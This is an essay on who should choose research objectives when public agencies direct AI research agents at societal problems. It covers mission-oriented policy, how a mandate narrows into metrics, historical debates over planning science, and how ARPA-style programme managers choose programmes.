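# Who should choose the objectives when public agencies direct AI at societal problems

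## How a public mandate becomes a task for an AI system

Governments pay for a large share of the world's research, and much of the money goes to agencies that work on a particular problem, such as a disease, a military threat or an unreliable power supply. Some governments now want AI systems to do part of this work. The US Genesis Mission, for example, is a federal programme that applies AI to a list of national science and technology challenges. These governments want to use research agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of research by themselves, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and analysing the results.

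Before an AI research agent receives its objective, a legislature, a ministry, a funding agency and a technical team may each have helped decide what the work is for. They have different knowledge and different claims to authority, and each chooses from the options the previous one left open.

### Missions and the agencies that run them

A mission is a public programme organised around a stated outcome, usually with a deadline, rather than a field of science. A mission-oriented agency funds research to achieve such outcomes, so it values a physics or biology project for what the project adds to defence, health or energy supply. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, channels most of its money through institutes nominally dedicated to particular diseases or other medical problems.

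People who agree on an agency's purpose can still disagree about how to pursue it. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, describe a long struggle over how the NIH should spend its budget. Both sides accept that the agency exists to improve health, but members of Congress and privately funded disease lobbies have wanted money aimed narrowly at promising treatments. Many biomedical researchers reply that nobody can find good treatments without first understanding the disease and how the body works, and the scientists who run the NIH have traditionally agreed.

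The Institute on Governance's *Mission Driven Research and Innovation* (2024) traces mission-oriented research back to the Longitude Prize, which the British government offered in the 1700s for a way of finding a ship's position at sea. Larrue's *The design and implementation of mission-oriented innovation policies* (2021) dates the first use of the term "mission-oriented" to 1967, when Alvin Weinberg argued that large-scale research of the nuclear and space kind should turn to problems such as pollution and energy. For the next few decades the term mostly meant defence and space programmes, and in the 1990s it expanded to include environmental goals. In 2018 the economist Mariana Mazzucato gave the idea its current form, in which a mission is bold, measurable and time-bound, and leaves room for several competing solutions. The European Union then committed 5 billion euros to five missions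 for the years to 2027, according to the OECD chapter *Mission-oriented innovation*.

The popularity of mission-oriented policy may have peaked. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* counted 241 active missions in September 2025, down from 261 a year earlier. Some early missions had finished, and governments were turning towards competitiveness and defence. Any such count is imprecise because officials also call ordinary programmes "missions", a practice critics call "mission-washing".

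### Technical end points and social conditions

People who want a major public effort against climate change or cancer often ask for a new Apollo programme or Manhattan Project. Foray and colleagues think these are the wrong models. Each project aimed to create one technological capability and ended once it existed. The government agency that paid for the technology was also its user, so nobody had to persuade a market to adopt it. Success was also easy to recognise, because people could see that the bomb worked and that the astronauts came home.

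A mission aimed at a social condition has none of these advantages. Many private and public bodies decide whether to use the research results, and most of them paid for little of the research. New technologies have to compete with old ones that powerful economic interests support. The mission also has no obvious end.

The more important difference between Apollo and poverty is whether people agree on what the problem is. Wanzenböck, Wesseling and colleagues, in *A framework for mission-oriented innovation policy*, separate disputes about a problem from disputes about its solution. Both the problem and the solution can be well defined and uncontested, or complex, uncertain and contested. Apollo had a settled problem and an unsettled solution, because everyone knew what landing on the Moon meant but engineers had to find out how to do it. With poverty, both are unsettled. People disagree about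 whether it is a matter of income, insecurity or social standing, and better engineering will not resolve that disagreement.

Shortly before the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor black families to the launch site to protest against the country's priorities. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play" and that NASA would call off the launch if doing so would solve the problems Abernathy described.

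Someone has to decide what a social mission's target measures, even when a number and a date make the mission look technical. In 2021, Australia's national science agency set out to reduce the impacts of drought by 30% by 2030. Those impacts could include lost harvests, farm debt and empty rivers, and choosing among them means deciding whose losses count. The OECD's *Framing missions to set them on the right course* reports that fewer than 40% of missions for net zero emissions have concrete, measurable targets, and that officials have had protracted debates over what a "net zero city" is. The OECD advises that partners can often start with agreed objectives and imperfect targets. That is sensible for people who will keep talking to each other, but riskier with an AI research agent, which will either optimise whatever score it has or fill the gap with its own reading of the instructions.

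### The chain of choices

In a hypothetical case, a parliament passes a law instructing the national water agency to make drinking water safe for every household. Some years later, an AI research agent is testing filter materials in a laboratory. The following decisions led from the law to those tests.

| Link | What someone decides | Who usually decides | In the water example |
|---|---|---|---|
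| Mandate | Which problem an agency has authority to act on | Legislature or head of government | Make drinking water safe for every household |
| Mission | Which outcome to promise, and by when | Ministers and senior officials, often after consultation | By 2035, no household drinks well water with unsafe levels of arsenic |
| Challenge | Which problem within the mission to fund work on | Agency leaders, expert committees, programme managers | Find better filter materials for private wells |
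| Target | What level of the outcome to reach | Agency officials, with researchers and industry | Halve the average cost of treating a litre by 2031 |
| Metric | Which quantity to measure | Programme managers and technical advisers | Arsenic captured per dollar of material in a standard laboratory test |
| Instruction or reward | What the agent should pursue, what it may do, when it must stop | The team that sets up the agent | Propose, make and test materials within a fixed budget; maximise the metric |

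*From mission definition to implementation* (Wittmann, Hufnagl and colleagues, 2021) describes missions as a series of "translations". High-level politics and public debate turn a societal challenge into a mission, ministries turn the mission into policy instruments, and funding agencies turn the instruments into results. Giving the work to an AI system adds another translation, into a task the system can act on.

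Each time a mandate is narrowed, part of the problem is left out. The mandate in the example also covers bacteria, lead pipes and wells that run dry. Ministers who promise to deal with arsenic have kept the part they consider urgent or winnable, and the programme no longer covers a household with lead pipes. Wittmann and colleagues write that no mission is equivalent to the challenge behind it. In one of their illustrations, the challenge is an ageing society with more deaths from cancer, and the mission is to reduce avoidable new cases through early detection and healthier living. That goal mostly leaves out people who already have cancer, although they are part of the original problem.

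Turning a mission into a challenge determines what kind of solution people will look for. The agency could connect remote houses to the public supply or pay for deeper wells, but once it asks for filter materials, it has a materials science problem. One reason to expect this narrowing is that, according to Larrue, the organisations that lead missions come mainly from science and technology policy and few of them consider social innovation, even though most missions aim to "pick problems, not solutions".

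When the agency sets a target for average cost, it loses sight of who benefits, because the average can halve while the poorest districts pay what they always paid. The metric, arsenic captured per dollar, is a proxy, which means it is used in place of something valued that is harder to measure. It leaves out most of the physical setting. Laboratory test water may contain arsenic and little else, whereas real groundwater often contains phosphate, which competes with arsenic for the same sites on many filter materials. The test also doesn't measure how often a family must change the cartridge or where the toxic waste goes.

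The final step tends to lose the reasons. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a real example from battery research. A system may search for solid materials with high ionic conductivity, which lets charged particles move through them easily. Somebody ranked conductivity above the stability of the battery's internal interfaces, ease of manufacture, recycling and environmental impact, and the system inherits that ranking. An agent in the water laboratory may well have read that phosphate interferes with filters, but if its reward depends only on the standard test, it gets no reward for using that knowledge. A gap between what a target or metric rewards and what people wanted is called misspecification.

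Narrowing a mandate is still reasonable, because nobody can run an experiment on "safe water", and the OECD warns that very broad missions become unmanageable. The decisions do not always follow the order in the table. Larrue found that most programmes arrive at their missions gradually, and Wittmann and colleagues stress that later stages feed back into earlier ones. For example, a failed field trial of filters might lead ministers to reconsider extending the public supply.

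Keeping the links separate helps evaluators identify which one failed. If families are still drinking arsenic in 2035, the mission may have been too ambitious, filters may have been the wrong thing to fund, or the laboratory test may have picked the wrong filter. Wittmann and colleagues take this point from the innovation researcher Henning Kroll, who argued that evaluators cannot tell such failures apart if they compare only the initial ambition with the final result.

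### What research agents change

According to Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), by late 2026 research agents can search the literature, form hypotheses, analyse data and write papers, and some operate scientific instruments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites internal OpenAI measurements showing that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August.

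How much of the chain an agent takes over depends on its autonomy, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) grades from 0 to 5. At level 3, people specify the objective, the available actions and the operating limits, and the system chooses and runs experiments within them, as in the bottom row of the table. At level 4, people supply high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review, and the system formulates the subsidiary questions. A water agency using a level 4 system might hand over the challenge and let the system choose the laboratory test. At level 5, the system can identify important problems unaided. King judges that present systems usually work in domains that people have chosen, with largely predetermined objectives, and rarely decide which problems are important.

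People still make most of the higher-level choices, and there is a good argument that those choices now matter more. When skilled researchers are scarce, a programme's results depend heavily on who does the work and how well. If competent work becomes easy to get for any problem on the list, a programme's usefulness depends more on which problems are listed. Törnberg adds that traditional grant panels judge the problem, the approach and the researcher together because human research capacity is scarce and unevenly spread. With agents, a public body could set the goals and fund progress towards them, leaving the approach open. Somebody would then have to choose the problem openly, as a separate decision.

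Choosing objectives still matters when AI makes research inexpensive, because other resources remain scarce. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) recalls the philosopher C. S. Peirce's complaint that hypotheses arrive in a flood while checking each one takes time, energy and money. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to allocating scarce resources, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) places it at validating what agents propose. In the water example, an agent might screen thousands of materials in simulation, but the agency can perhaps afford to install only five of them in real wells for a year, and would use the metric to choose them. The argument is weaker for mathematics and software, where an agent can often check its own results and an agency may soon be able to try most of what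 it can think of.

### Three questions about choosing

Arguments about who should set research objectives often run three questions together.

Who actually chooses the objectives is a question of fact, and the answer may not be the person who signed the document. A minister announces the arsenic mission, but the adviser who picked the test water may have had more influence on which filter families end up with.

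Who is *competent* to choose depends on knowledge and judgement, and can differ at each step from mandate to task. Competence can be partly tested. *TasteVal* (2026), for instance, found that the AI model Opus 5.5 chose AI research experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as an expert baseline.

Who is *entitled* to choose the objectives is a question of legitimate authority, which no test of skill can settle. Institutions answer it by assigning decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to make or change a particular choice. Törnberg similarly argues that experiments on groups of agents can show whether the agents keep to their objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. On legitimacy, he turns to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that research priorities should reflect informed deliberation about what society needs.

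The exchange at the Apollo launch shows how easily people talk past each other about public goals. Paine answered that NASA knew how to reach the Moon but not how to end poverty. Abernathy was protesting what the country had decided to spend its money on, not the engineers' skill, so greater technical ability would not have answered his objection.

Törnberg proposes that people keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and answer for it to those affected, while agents decide how to pursue the goals. This is a reasonable starting point, but ends and means are hard to keep separate. The choice of test water determines whether families with phosphate in their wells get a filter that works, even though it looks like a technical detail well suited to a chemist or a capable machine. The chemist may be the best person to design the test and still have no authority to decide whose wells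 it should represent.

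## The rival claims to set research objectives

Long before AI research agents existed, scientists, politicians and philosophers disagreed about who should decide what publicly funded research is for. Some argued that scientists should decide, because only they can tell which problems they are ready to solve. Others argued that the public is entitled to decide, because it pays for the research and lives with the results. These arguments still shape how public agencies work, but most assume that humans do the research.

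### Planning science for human needs

The best-known case for planning science came from J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and communist. In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded his book of the same name, Bernal (1938) pointed out that the world already had the technical means to feed everyone. In his view, hunger, war and much disease continued only because societies kept outdated political and economic systems. He thought well-funded research would probably overcome other evils, such as diseases that still seemed incurable. He therefore considered denying money to valuable research only one step removed from starving people. Bernal concluded that society should consciously direct science towards human needs, but could not fully do so under capitalism.

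Much of Bernal's argument for planning research does not depend on his communism. He warned that scientists who ignore the social effects of research become a tool of other people's purposes. Something always sets the direction of research, so anyone who objects to planning has to defend what would set it instead, such as military budgets or commercial demand.

Bernal's main premise was that the state should support science at all only because it is useful. Politicians far from his politics now take this for granted. Pielke (2014), in *In Retrospect*, gives the example of Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican senator who in 2011 wanted the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to concentrate on research that would improve lives and create jobs.

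Bernal was much less clear about who decides what people need. He expected science to show which personal and social desires were "real" and which were "fantastic", so scientifically trained planners would correct the public's wishes as well as serve them. His own example also weakens his case, because better-planned research will not feed people if political systems keep them hungry when there is enough food.

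### Leaving the choice to scientists

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, watched the planning movement grow in Britain and thought its aim was "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagines a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them fails because few pieces in each share fit together. Giving each helper a full set works little better because nobody builds on anyone else's progress. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that each piece placed shows the others what to try next. If a manager directed every move, the group could act only on what that one person saw.

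Polanyi thought that scientists already work like the third group. They read each other's results and move to wherever their skills can now add most. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can also judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping areas of judgement form a chain from astronomy to medicine. Funders can use this shared opinion to find growing fields and people worth backing, but a ministry cannot replace it because no official could know enough.

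Polanyi's other argument is that nobody can foresee how a discovery will be used. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, but "you cannot shape it". On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If two well-informed people could not foresee the use of a forty-year-old theory, Einstein could hardly have chosen his problem with that use in mind.

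The bomb is an awkward example for him, though. Although nobody developed relativity for its practical uses, the US government planned the Manhattan Project and set the objective that thousands of scientists worked towards. Polanyi accepted that scientists might take on public tasks in an emergency, and he expressly excluded from his argument the large amount of research done in government and industrial laboratories. As Márta Fehér explains, he separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which serves practical ends. He was defending academic research, so his argument gives a water agency little reason not to tell its own laboratory to work on water.

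Polanyi's historical evidence is also weaker than he believed. In 1945 the committee that advised on university funding in Britain asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects, so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The Royal Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities seem to have taken almost no notice. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists choose for themselves. But the Royal Society could only give advice, so its failure shows little about what an agency with a budget could do.

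The physicist Harvey Brooks, quoted in *Science Policy and Its Myths*, called the question of whether science can be planned purely rhetorical, because governments already plan it, often implicitly and as a by-product of other decisions. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, accepts Polanyi's warnings about economic pressure on science but argues for more moderate conclusions.

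The jigsaw analogy also leaves out the choice of which problem to solve, because everyone at the table already wants to complete the same picture. A public agency has to make that choice. Polanyi judged scientific work by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, the last of which combined accuracy, theoretical importance and the interest of the subject. None of these standards covers who would benefit from a discovery. Scientists who follow them may know better than any minister which arsenic filter is feasible and still have no basis for deciding whether arsenic should come before lead pipes.

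### Bush, Kilgore and control of the money

The United States faced these disagreements in the 1940s, when it tried to design a national science foundation. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, introduced a series of bills to create one from 1942 onwards. Wartime planning had impressed him, and he wanted to tie federal research to national priorities. According to Kevles's *Changed Partnership*, these included help for small businesses, pollution control and cheap electricity for rural areas. Kilgore wanted to spread the money across the country and to put representatives of labour, agriculture and small business on the foundation's advisory board.

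Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, agreed that public funding should continue but disliked almost everything else in the plan. Mazuzan writes in *The National Science Foundation* that Bush arranged for President Roosevelt to ask him for a report, partly to counter Kilgore. In that report, *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), Bush argued that scientists following their own curiosity would produce the basic knowledge on which new medicines, industries and weapons depend. He wanted the government to support the best researchers wherever they worked, through a foundation overseen by a part-time board of distinguished citizens who would appoint its director.

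Bush testified in 1947 that the foundation should be fully responsible to the people through Congress, according to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*. But he worried about political pressure on the choice of research, and his friend James Conant, the president of Harvard, told Congress that a board "is hard to get at and harder still to push around".

Congress passed a bill along Bush's lines in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Truman Library reproduces, he objected that the bill gave control of national policy and large sums of public money to people who were "essentially private citizens". The board's 24 members would meet once a year and its executive committee six times, and the president could not hold the director responsible because both bodies stood between them. Most members would come from institutions that could apply for the grants.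 Truman expected this conflict of interest to raise suspicions of favouritism even if every member was honest.

This is the best reply to Bush, because expertise in physics does not stop a physicist from wanting more money for physics. Truman's alternative had its own weakness, because by "control by the people" he meant control by the president, as M. Anthony Mills (2026) points out in *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?*. The law of 1950 divided the power. The president, with the Senate's consent, appointed the NSF's director and a 24-member National Science Board, which set the agency's policies and had to approve the director's main decisions.

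In April 2026 President Trump dismissed the board. The White House cited doubts about whether officials without Senate confirmation could use the powers that Congress had given the board. Congress had dropped the confirmation requirement in 2011. About a month after the dismissals, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would let political appointees approve, reject or end individual research grants. Mills wants Congress to restore confirmation because he thinks a board accountable to Congress has more legitimacy and is harder for one president to control. He thinks Bush was right about the danger of presidential power, and Truman was right that scientists would become one more group competing for public funds.

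Neither Bush nor Kilgore got the single central agency for science that both had imagined. By 1950 the navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the NIH were already paying for much of the research that Bush had wanted to bring together. The NSF's first real budget was $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed. Most federal money for basic research therefore came from agencies with practical missions. That was closer to Kilgore's idea of tying research to national priorities, although defence and medicine received far more money than pollution control.

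### Kitcher's ideal deliberation

Bush trusted eminent experts, while Truman trusted an elected president. Kitcher, whose idea of informed deliberation Törnberg draws on, asked in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* what a good choice of research agenda would look like, whoever made it. He rejected a simple vote, because most people know little about what research could offer them. He also rejected leaving the agenda to scientists, who may neglect what other people need. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches the one an ideal group of citizens would choose.

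1. The group represents the range of views in society, and each member arrives with personal preferences about what research should achieve.
2. Scientists tutor the members on what each line of research has found and where it might lead. Someone who wanted to spend everything on a cancer cure may learn that the cure depends on basic cell biology, and change their mind.
3. The members learn about each other's needs and revise their preferences again, because each wants an outcome that the others can accept.
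4. They draw up a list of the results worth pursuing and decide how much each one matters. If they cannot agree on a single list, they look for one that everybody considers fair, and they vote only as a last resort.
5. Experts estimate how likely particular projects are to produce those results, and the members then settle the budget and the agenda.

The group would also set moral limits on how scientists carry out the research, and decide how society should apply the results.

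In this procedure, scientists supply knowledge in the second and fifth steps but have no more say than other citizens over which results matter. Kitcher and the philosopher Julian Reiss used the standard to criticise medical research for spending so little on diseases that mainly kill poor people. A group that included those people and took their needs seriously would hardly have agreed to this allocation.

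Kitcher's standard is hard for a real agency to apply. It requires institutions to arrive at the agenda that an ideal conversation among citizens would have produced, whether or not anyone holds that conversation. Nobody can observe that agenda, so two agencies with opposite priorities can each insist that the ideal citizens would have agreed with them. The political theorist Mark Brown objected that Kitcher substitutes an imagined agreement for democratic politics and neglects the institutions through which people are actually represented. The philosopher Arnon Keren questioned why the result of a hypothetical deliberation should be the measure of science at all.

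These objections are serious for anyone who hoped to derive a budget from the ideal. They matter less if the ideal is used only to find people who would have good reason to reject an agenda. The families with lead pipes could reasonably ask why the water agency chose arsenic. If the agency has no answer, it has learned that they may have good reason to object, even if no philosopher can tell it how to divide the money. Finding out what those families really want takes practical methods of consultation, which Kitcher's theory does not supply.

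### Problems that research may not solve

A fair deliberation could still choose a problem that research is poorly suited to solving. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix the problems of its poorest city neighbourhoods. Politics is part of the reason, since changes to schools or housing threaten established interests in a way that a Moon landing does not. Nelson thought ignorance was another part. Even people who agree on a goal such as better schooling often do not know how to achieve it, and spending more on research does not reliably produce that knowledge.

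In 2008 Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz compared vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains most of its own solution. It works in much the same way in different clinics, and doctors can usually tell whether it prevents the disease. A reading method depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home, so a method that succeeds in one school may fail in the next without anyone knowing why. Nelson and Sarewitz proposed three tests for whether a technological fix is likely to work:

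- The technology itself embodies most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People can judge the results by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
- A standard technical core already exists for researchers to improve.

A filter material does reasonably well on these tests. Getting thousands of households to replace their cartridges on time does badly, and the material is of little use unless they do. The tests reflect current knowledge, so they cannot prove that a problem will never yield to research. But they give an agency a reason to ask, before it writes a challenge, whether a lack of technical knowledge is really the obstacle, a question Bernal could also have asked about hunger.

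### Missions set by the state

Mazzucato, whose ideas have shaped the European Union's missions, is more optimistic about what public direction can achieve. She starts from the claim that innovation has a direction as well as a speed. Private investors follow expected profits, which may not lead to clean energy or treatments for neglected diseases. Governments already influence the direction, and Mazzucato argues that public money supported much of the technology in smartphones, including the internet, satellite positioning and touchscreens. She concludes that governments should choose the direction openly. In her view, only governments can finance changes as large as decarbonisation, coordinate everyone involved, and share the costs and benefits fairly.

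Some of her critics dispute the history. Rodney Yerger traces the greatest advance in touchscreens to the doctoral research of Wayne Westerman at the University of Delaware. Westerman co-founded a company to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2005. Public money supported some of the research behind touchscreens, but no official had set a mission to produce a touchscreen phone. If Yerger is right, the case fits Bush's view, because it shows the value of public funding without showing that governments are good at choosing objectives.

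Others point to missions that fell short. In 2010 the US government set out to end several forms of homelessness within five or ten years. Its plan had clear goals and involved charities and businesses as well as public bodies. David Lucas and Christopher Boudreaux found that the federal budget for homelessness had doubled by 2022, while the number of homeless people had hardly changed. This is strong evidence against the idea that a bold goal and more money are enough. It is weaker evidence about research missions, because most of the effort went into housing and services. Homelessness among veterans also fell by about half, according to the government's own annual count.

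Across the wider record, governments have rarely collected the evidence that would show whether they choose missions well or badly. Maral Batbaatar and colleagues collected 49 missions from the published literature. The missions' originators described a third of them as successful, 8% had failed, and the rest were still running. Only about half had a deadline, and nobody had compared any mission's costs with its benefits or asked what else the money could have funded.

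In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, Atkinson, who runs a US technology policy think tank, focuses on what missions displace. He accepts that a democratic society may decide to put cleaner oceans first, but he objects when advocates promise that such missions will also make an economy more competitive, without acknowledging any trade-offs. He would ask whether the problem a mission addresses deserves scarce public money, whether innovation policy is the best tool for it, and whether the promised economic benefits are real. He favors construction research because it could both lower housing costs and build competitive firms.

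Asking the first two questions would improve almost any mission. The third is a fair question for advocates who promise growth, but it is a poor general test. A cheap arsenic filter for poor villages may never create a competitive industry and could still be worth paying for. Critics who would rather governments offered tax relief for research and let firms choose the objectives face the same difficulty. Firms respond to customers who can pay, so this policy also determines whose needs count, though less visibly.

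### When agents do much of the research

AI research agents weaken Polanyi's claim that nobody at the centre could know enough to direct research. An agent can read across far more fields than any person, and its copies can share results immediately. A central team using such agents can see much more of the whole than the manager Polanyi imagined. It would still miss some of what scientists know because, as Polanyi argued, people learn research methods partly by working beside a master and cannot write all of them down. Polanyi also wanted scientists to choose their own problems because he thought they did their best work on problems that absorbed them. This argument has less force when agents do the research, since there is no obvious reason to expect the same of software.

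His argument from unpredictability is stronger. When Einstein began work on relativity, no scattered knowledge about atomic bombs existed for a machine to collect from the literature. Inexpensive agents reduce the cost of exploring directions with no known use, which is a good reason for a mission agency to leave some of its computing budget without set targets.

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy also depends on helpers who notice different things, and a thousand copies of one model might all try the same piece. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) warns that research methods become less diverse when many groups query the same models. The danger grows if funders also use AI naively to judge proposals, because it may favor those that resemble past work. An agency that wants the benefits Polanyi described would have to fund variety deliberately, by using different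 models and supporting people who disagree with their output.

Nelson's distinction probably becomes more important with AI agents. Agents can speed up work that they can test in a simulation or an automated laboratory, but a trial of a reading method still takes a school year. If agencies fund the work where agents make the fastest progress, they will favour problems like the Moon landing over problems like the ghetto, even if nobody has decided that the first kind matters more.

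Jimenez and colleagues want agents to search through large numbers of possibilities while people decide which ones matter. They describe a system called Denario that identified, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity mathematically consistent. They want people to set the direction partly because they think people are better at framing meaningful questions. That reason could stop holding, since AI systems may become better at it. Truman's objection to Bush did not depend on who was more intelligent, so it would also apply to a machine. Even if an agent could predict the result of every project, families with arsenic in their wells and families with lead pipes would still be competing for the same budget.

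AI could make Kitcher's ideal look more practical than it is. Patient, inexpensive AI tutors might help ordinary citizens understand their research options, but the tutors' designers would influence what those citizens came to want. An agency could even have a model play all the representatives. This would produce a definite agenda within hours, but no resident would have agreed to it, and none could question the representatives or vote them out.

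## Programme managers: how the ARPA agencies choose

Truman vetoed Bush's foundation partly because the president could not hold its director responsible. In 1958 the US government created a research agency that was organised differently, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), at first called ARPA. It hires experts for a few years and lets each of them design and run a research programme. Its staff can fund a project without a panel's agreement, and it has no board of eminent scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* credits DARPA-funded research with contributing to precision-guided missiles, stealth and the internet. Governments have since copied the model for energy, health and science in general.

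These experts are called programme managers, or programme directors at some of the agencies. The same person often picks the challenge, sets the target and chooses the metric, and so controls several links in the chain from mandate to task. If the water agency worked this way, one manager might decide to look for filter materials, promise to halve the cost of treatment by 2031 and choose the test water.

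### How a DARPA programme begins

Candidates for programme manager arrive with a programme in mind. A former manager said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that a practice pitch is the biggest part of the interview. The same manager estimated that nine times out of ten, the recruit ends up running a modified version of the pitched programme or a different one, because colleagues and visiting researchers suggest better ideas.

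According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, managers typically serve less than five years, and the agency values the urgency this creates. New managers often take over a departing colleague's projects while they talk to researchers and work out what to propose. They then must answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, devised for judging proposed programmes. The table paraphrases the questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* and adds what each helps screen out.

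| What the manager must answer | What the question screens out |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? | Vague aims, and aims that only a specialist could challenge |
| How do people do it now, and what limits them? | Work that repeats what others have done or fixes something that already works |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | Small improvements, and hopes with no technical reason behind them |
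| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Clever research that nobody would use |
| What are the risks? | Plans whose authors have not thought about how they could fail |
| How much will it cost? | Ambitions out of proportion to the money |
| How long will it take? | Problems that a programme of a few years could not move |
| What are the midterm and final "exams"? | Programmes that nobody could ever declare a failure |

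A manager who has good answers can pitch the programme to DARPA's Tech Council, which consists of the agency's leadership and the heads of its offices. The Computing Community Consortium (2021) describes a half-hour presentation followed by half an hour of questions. Soon afterwards the manager learns whether to go ahead or start again. DARPA's director gives final approval.

The manager then publishes a call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement, and companies, universities and other laboratories compete for the work. Each winning team agrees to milestones, some of which are "go/no-go" tests that it must pass to continue. The manager follows the work closely, moves money towards promising approaches and can end a contract early.

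Heilmeier's questions are good at exposing a weak technical plan but less useful for finding out whether the public wants the programme. A manager can answer "Who cares?" by naming the people who would use the technology, without mentioning anyone who might object to it. The manager also proposes the exams, so a programme can pass them all even if they measure the wrong thing.

### Four agencies with different mandates

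| Agency | Mandate | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (1958) | Technology for the US military | Part of the Defense Department, whose secretary chooses its director | US freedom of information law applies, but some work is secret |
| ARPA-E (funded from 2009) | Energy technology that reduces imports and emissions and improves efficiency | Part of the Energy Department; the president nominates its director and the Senate confirms the choice | US freedom of information law applies; outside experts score proposals |
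| ARPA-H (2022) | Breakthroughs in health | Housed within the NIH, but its director reports to the health secretary | US freedom of information law applies |
| ARIA (launched 2023) | Breakthroughs in any field of science or technology | Ministers set the budget and appoint the chair but do not choose the research | Exempt from UK freedom of information law |

Congress funds the three American agencies year by year, so politicians can threaten them without interfering in individual projects. The White House budget office once proposed ending ARPA-E, arguing that private companies were better placed to pay for such research, but Congress kept the agency.

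ARPA-H has extended Heilmeier's list. The University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024) reproduces a version in which a ninth question covers how the programme will handle cost, accessibility and user experience so that everyone has fair access to the result. A tenth covers how people might misperceive or misuse the programme. Both questions make managers consider people who are absent from the pitch, but the managers still answer on their behalf.

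The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its managers the most freedom. techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA* describes a founding plan in which the agency's leaders, rather than ministers, decide what to research. Each programme director runs the review, selection and funding of projects in a programme worth between £10 million and £100 million, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. ARIA does not serve a particular sector, such as the military or the energy system, and before its launch a committee of MPs complained that it was "a brand in search of a product". Its directors therefore choose which problems deserve public money as well as how to tackle them.

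Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation that had to move quickly. ARIA publishes its programme plans and the names of the teams it funds, but the public has no right under the Act to see the ideas it turned down or the advice its directors received, which an outsider would need to question a choice. DARPA has worked under the American freedom of information law for decades, which weakens the ministers' argument about burden.

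### What managers do with their discretion

The best evidence on programme managers comes from ARPA-E, because the agency asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its managers depart from the scores. Only its director can formally approve funding, but the director nearly always follows the manager's recommendation.

ARPA-E's 2010 programme on batteries for electric cars shows how much a manager decides. Congress had told the agency to reduce energy imports and emissions. The programme turned this into a target of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Cheaper batteries were supposed to put more electric cars on the road and so reduce oil use. The agency selected nine of the 74 proposals it received.

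Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals to programmes of this kind from 2009 to 2015. To estimate which proposals ordinary peer review would have chosen, they ranked those in each programme by average score and took as many from the top as the programme had selected. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had ranked too low to be chosen this way.

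The managers took account of the reviewers' scores. A proposal that scored one point higher on the five-point scale was 19 percentage points more likely to be selected. But among proposals with the same average, managers tended to pick those that divided the reviewers. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did it little harm. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the scores.

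Projects below the line did about as well as the rest at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. But when Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average, projects below the line under that ranking were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

These results suggest that managers can overrule reviewers without an obvious loss in the first few years. They do not show that managers choose better than panels, because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. Energy technologies can also take decades to have any effect. Kearney discloses investing for a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

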